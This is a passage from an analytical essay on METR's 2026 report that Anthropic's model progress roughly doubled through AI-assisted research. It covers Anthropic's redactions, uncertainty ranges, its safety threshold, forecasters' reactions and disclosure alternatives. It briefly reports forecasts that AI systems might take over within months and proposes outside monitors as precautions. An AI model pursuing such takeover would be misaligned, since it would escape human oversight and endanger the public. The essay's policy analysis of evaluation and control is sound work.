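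Repeated alarms may also make it harder for the public to recognise a real danger. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, thinks there is a real danger of AI helping someone to build a biological weapon or attack essential services. But he complained that constant predictions of doom had left him unable to tell whether a newly predicted catastrophe was genuine or a company was about to sell shares. Phillips drew the opposite lesson from the fable of the boy who cried wolf, because the wolf does eventually come. Both agree that claims should come with evidence, which Jones thought Coxon and Hubinger had failed to provide. METR's investigation of the break-in met that standard much better than Coxon and Hubinger's estimates did, because it described what particular agents had done.

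Some of the political response was cooperative. In his second essay, Amodei credited the White House with an accord that recommended steps similar to his embedded evaluators, and with arranging a hotline for the United States and China to report AI incidents to each other. Both followed within months of the break-in, though Trump's dismissal of the danger makes it hard to know which warning, if any, persuaded his administration. The hotline is a small measure, but few other responses to AI warnings have given two competing governments a reason to talk.

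## METR's 2026 report on Anthropic: a conclusion published without most of its evidence

On 5 November 2026 METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Anthropic let METR publish this conclusion but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers speed up. Rival companies could therefore learn that AI had sped up Anthropic's research without learning how, while other readers had to rely on METR's judgment.

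### What METR could see

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on eleven weeks of work inside the company, from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. They interviewed around fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing, staffing and the use of AI. Anthropic also showed them measurements from training and forecasts for a future model. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use the company's models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

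*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR worked from records and interviews, that it did not ask to try the unreleased models, and that Anthropic could refuse individual requests. Even so, the records covered models that were little known outside the company. When METR included these unreleased models, dating each from when most employees could use it, a lasting change in the pace of progress looked more likely. From the released models alone, someone could argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued at its old pace. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), where RSI means recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI, notes that the estimated speed-up rose from about 1.7 in a recent Anthropic system card to about 1.9.

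### How sure METR was

The figure of 1.9 comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores rose after October 2025 with how fast they rose between March 2024 and October 2025. The later pace was 1.9 times the earlier one, equivalent to nearly two years' worth of progress in one year.

The 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 accounts only for uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed other assumptions, such as how the difficulty of the test tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also make the later increase look bigger than it was.

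METR based its overall judgment partly on evidence it couldn't publish. Most of the team thought Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the earlier rate, but said 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise them. The judgment covers only well-specified tasks, where someone can state the problem clearly and grade the answer. Nobody knows how much of the gain carries over to work without clear answers.

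METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If the pace had exactly doubled, AI would account for nearly ten of the twelve extra months of progress. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause, but hiring and other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Anthropic's own researchers disagreed about how much of the acceleration was due to AI. One said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now tried far more of them. Researchers described "signs of life" in the most important parts of training, but AI could not yet make major contributions there by itself.

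### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic could remove any non-public information without METR's consent, but METR kept the right to disclose any removals and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR used that right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing the removed material.

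*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) and *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) help show how the published conclusions compare with the missing evidence.

| Subject | What METR published | What Anthropic removed |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of improvement | Test scores rising 1.9 times as fast | Key intermediate measures and estimates of progress in algorithms |
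| AI's share of the speed-up | A guess of about 80% | METR's reasons for the guess |
| Obstacles | None obvious that would prevent further acceleration over the next year | The analysis of possible obstacles |
| Future models | No forecasts | Details of Anthropic's forecasts |

METR wrote that much of the unpublished evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain. Other experts might have reached a different figure from the same evidence, so publishing it would have let readers judge METR's interpretation as well as check its calculations.

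### What rivals could learn

Anthropic had already said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research. About six weeks before METR's report, it estimated the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5. METR's report did more to make these claims credible than to add new information. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year, and Mowshowitz was surprised that so many well-informed people, including METR's team, had not expected a substantial one. A rival that had dismissed Anthropic's figures as boasting would have had more reason to believe them after 5 November.

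The removed details would probably have been more useful to competitors. The analysis of obstacles could help a competitor see which delays to tackle first, and the estimates of progress in algorithms could help it judge whether to spend its next billion dollars on researchers or chips. Rivals could still infer from the redactions that Anthropic had something worth finding out, much as Flerov had inferred secret research from the missing fission papers, but that hint is far less useful than the details.

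Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, said in a post on X that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. Both reasons can apply to the same redacted passage, because a method that would speed up a rival also gives Anthropic an advantage. Outsiders can't tell how much Anthropic would have published if it had cared only about safety. Anthropic could help them by labelling each redaction with its reason and letting METR say whether it agreed.

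Anthropic also benefited from what it allowed METR to publish. Two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading, METR, an independent group, reported that the company's research was going twice as fast, while competitors got none of the details. No evidence shows that the report influenced investors, and METR, not Anthropic, controlled the conclusions. But publishing a conclusion without its evidence suits a company selling shares better than full disclosure or silence would.

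### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In August, however, Anthropic had made its speed-up look smaller than its own figures suggested. In that month's edition of its regular risk report, it acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, though "not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version, which put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that a factor above two seemed plausible. From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a speed-up by a factor of 1.97.

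The public wording was accurate, but as METR pointed out, "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the main assessment, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, and also thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

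This doesn't fit well with the theory that Anthropic exaggerates its models' abilities to attract money, because here it played down a result that might have impressed investors. It had a reason to, since acknowledging a factor of two would have meant admitting that it might have crossed a threshold in its own safety policy. Without METR's access, nobody outside the company would have known how close to two the private estimate was.

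METR had also found problems in the February version of the report, which it reviewed in May (METR, 2026). It agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low, but didn't think Anthropic's evidence established this. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research a great deal before fully automating it, which is roughly what METR reported in November. A second reader can catch small mistakes like the miscounted answer, but outsiders can't check the redacted parts of METR's own assessment for them.

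### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra explains that the company meets it if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. In early November, Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, concluded on 6 November that Anthropic had already met it.

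Four days later Anthropic amended its filing to say that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. METR's report, published five days before the change, may have made it harder to wait. But METR's information came from Anthropic, which had been warning of the same thing a few days earlier, so the company would probably have made the statement soon anyway. By citing its expectations, it also avoided saying whether METR's estimate of the current speed-up was right.

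### Forecasts built on a redacted report

Forecasters reacted within days. On 10 November the AI Futures Project published an update whose authors all thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down a lot. Previously, the author with the earliest forecast had given a 50% chance of it arriving before 2029. They now gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the update as a response to METR's report. It also describes new predictions by Paul Christiano, who had argued in 2023 for publishing such evidence. Christiano now thought AI systems might take over within 6 to 12 months, and called for a pause until security and alignment were much better.

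Cotra's reasoning shows that a reader can work out a lot from the headline alone. AI progress comes from better algorithms and more computing. Since growth in computing had not sped up, algorithms must account for all the extra progress. If computing had supplied a third of the earlier progress, algorithms would have to improve 2.5 times as fast to double the total (1/3 + 2/3 × 2.5 = 2). If computing had supplied half, they would have to improve three times as fast.

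Researchers also need computing for their experiments. Cotra assumes that experiments and labour matter about equally, so that the rate of discovery rises with the square root of the labour. If p is the overall speed-up and c is computing's share of the earlier progress, AI must multiply the researchers' labour by

((p − c) / (1 − c))².

Cotra estimates that a doubling would require a speedup of about four to nine times. She then raises the estimate to about ten, because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. The two figures are close, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence because people had voted with emoji.

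The next table applies the formula to METR's whole range, before any adjustment for harder discoveries.

| Overall speed-up | Labour multiplier if computing supplied a third | Labour multiplier if computing supplied half |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 9 |
| 3 | 16 | 25 |

METR could not rule out that the AI doubled what researchers can do, as a good assistant would, or that it multiplied it by 25, in which case it would be doing most of the work. The removed evidence might have helped narrow that range. Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation of the doubling leads to superintelligence within a year. She and the AI Futures Project had to base such forecasts on a number whose main evidence they couldn't examine. The forecasts do at least warn people who would otherwise have assumed that progress was steady.

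### Google and the British Parliament

There is little sign so far that the report changed a rival's plans. In October, before it came out, Decrypt reported that Google DeepMind had seen no significant speed-up in its progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. In an interview published on 29 November and reported by The News International, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. He may have had new results, or he may not have wanted Google to look slower than Anthropic. This change in how Google describes its research is weak evidence that Google has changed the research, and it was already using AI heavily.

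The clearest official response came from Britain, where the chair of the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade wrote to Anthropic on 27 November asking for the full report. White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but would not provide the missing material (White 2026). She accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard to verify and called this a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing.

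The chair, Byrne (2026), wrote back the same day to ask for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that commercial sensitivity justified withholding the evidence from the public, but not from a committee whose job is to scrutinise AI. He added that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

His request is a useful test of Anthropic's explanation. A parliamentary committee does not build AI, so giving it the evidence would help a rival only if someone leaked it. Leaks are a real risk, and a few specialists might need to read the material on the politicians' behalf. But if Anthropic also refuses confidential access under strict conditions, the danger of speeding up other developers will be a less convincing reason for that refusal than it was for refusing to publish.

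### Other ways to publish

Publishing everything would let any expert check METR's reasoning, but it would also give every developer Anthropic's account of what was speeding up and slowing down its research. In the race models, the leader and its rivals are often less careful when the gap between them is narrower. Companies would also be less willing to give evaluators access, and without redactions there may have been no report at all. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them if the report could not have been published without them.

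Conclusions alone can still help competitors who want to slow down. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint between two firms requires each to see how fast the other is moving, and METR published an estimate of Anthropic's pace. But the firms in the model need to see each other's pace continually, and METR has given only one estimate for one company. Google's statements don't provide a comparable estimate, because Google measures its progress on its own index.

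A delayed release would suit evidence that soon loses its value to competitors. If they would work out one of Anthropic's methods within eight months, publishing the details after a year would give them almost nothing, and researchers could then check whether METR had interpreted the evidence well. METR could publish a hash of the full report now, as Anthropic did with its reports of software flaws, to prove later that nobody had altered it. But a year is too long for an official who must decide what to do about a speed-up that forecasters expect to transform AI research in 2027.

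Governments could see the evidence sooner in private. But they have their own defence and economic interests, and an agency that learned how to speed up AI research might want to do so. Sharing is also mostly voluntary. In September, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British institute for testing. The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress subpoena the company, and Mowshowitz agrees. A subpoena would remove Anthropic's choice over who sees the evidence, though Congress would still have to keep it secret.

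Anthropic prefers to share sensitive information with evaluators. Three weeks before METR's report, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It explained that some information could help malicious people or was commercially sensitive, so evaluators would examine it and share evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public. METR published its conclusions but much less of the evidence.

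That arrangement relies heavily on one evaluator's independence. METR disclosed that a member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the person's work. It also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between safety and making models more capable midway through the study, before METR had reached a conclusion. METR was open about all this, but it is still under pressure because it needs Anthropic's permission to return.

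A second team could examine the same confidential evidence and publish its own estimate. If METR put the speed-up at 2 and the other team put it at 1.3, readers would know that the evidence was open to interpretation, and rivals would still not have seen any of it. This would take some of Anthropic's staff time and slightly raise the risk of leaks. The company already works with other evaluators, including SecureBio and Accenture. METR describes its purpose as informing the public, and readers who can't see the evidence would learn more from two separate judgments than from a longer explanation of one.

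Evaluators could also tie each result to a precaution. A rule might require a company to bring in outside monitors once AI made its research 1.5 times as fast, and to wait 60 days before using each new model for research once AI made it twice as fast. The evaluator would publish only the range the company was in and the precautions it now had to take. Officials would then know what to demand, and rivals would learn very little.

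Such a rule would need more than one threshold. Anthropic's August statement in effect said only whether a single threshold had been crossed, and it left out the figure of 1.97. If the first threshold had been 1.5, that figure would already have required some action. The rule would also have to specify how to treat uncertainty, because METR's range of 1.3 to 3 extends above and below each threshold. Acting on the top of the range would bring precautions sooner but cause some false alarms, while acting on the bottom would let a company wait until it was almost certain that a threshold had been crossed.
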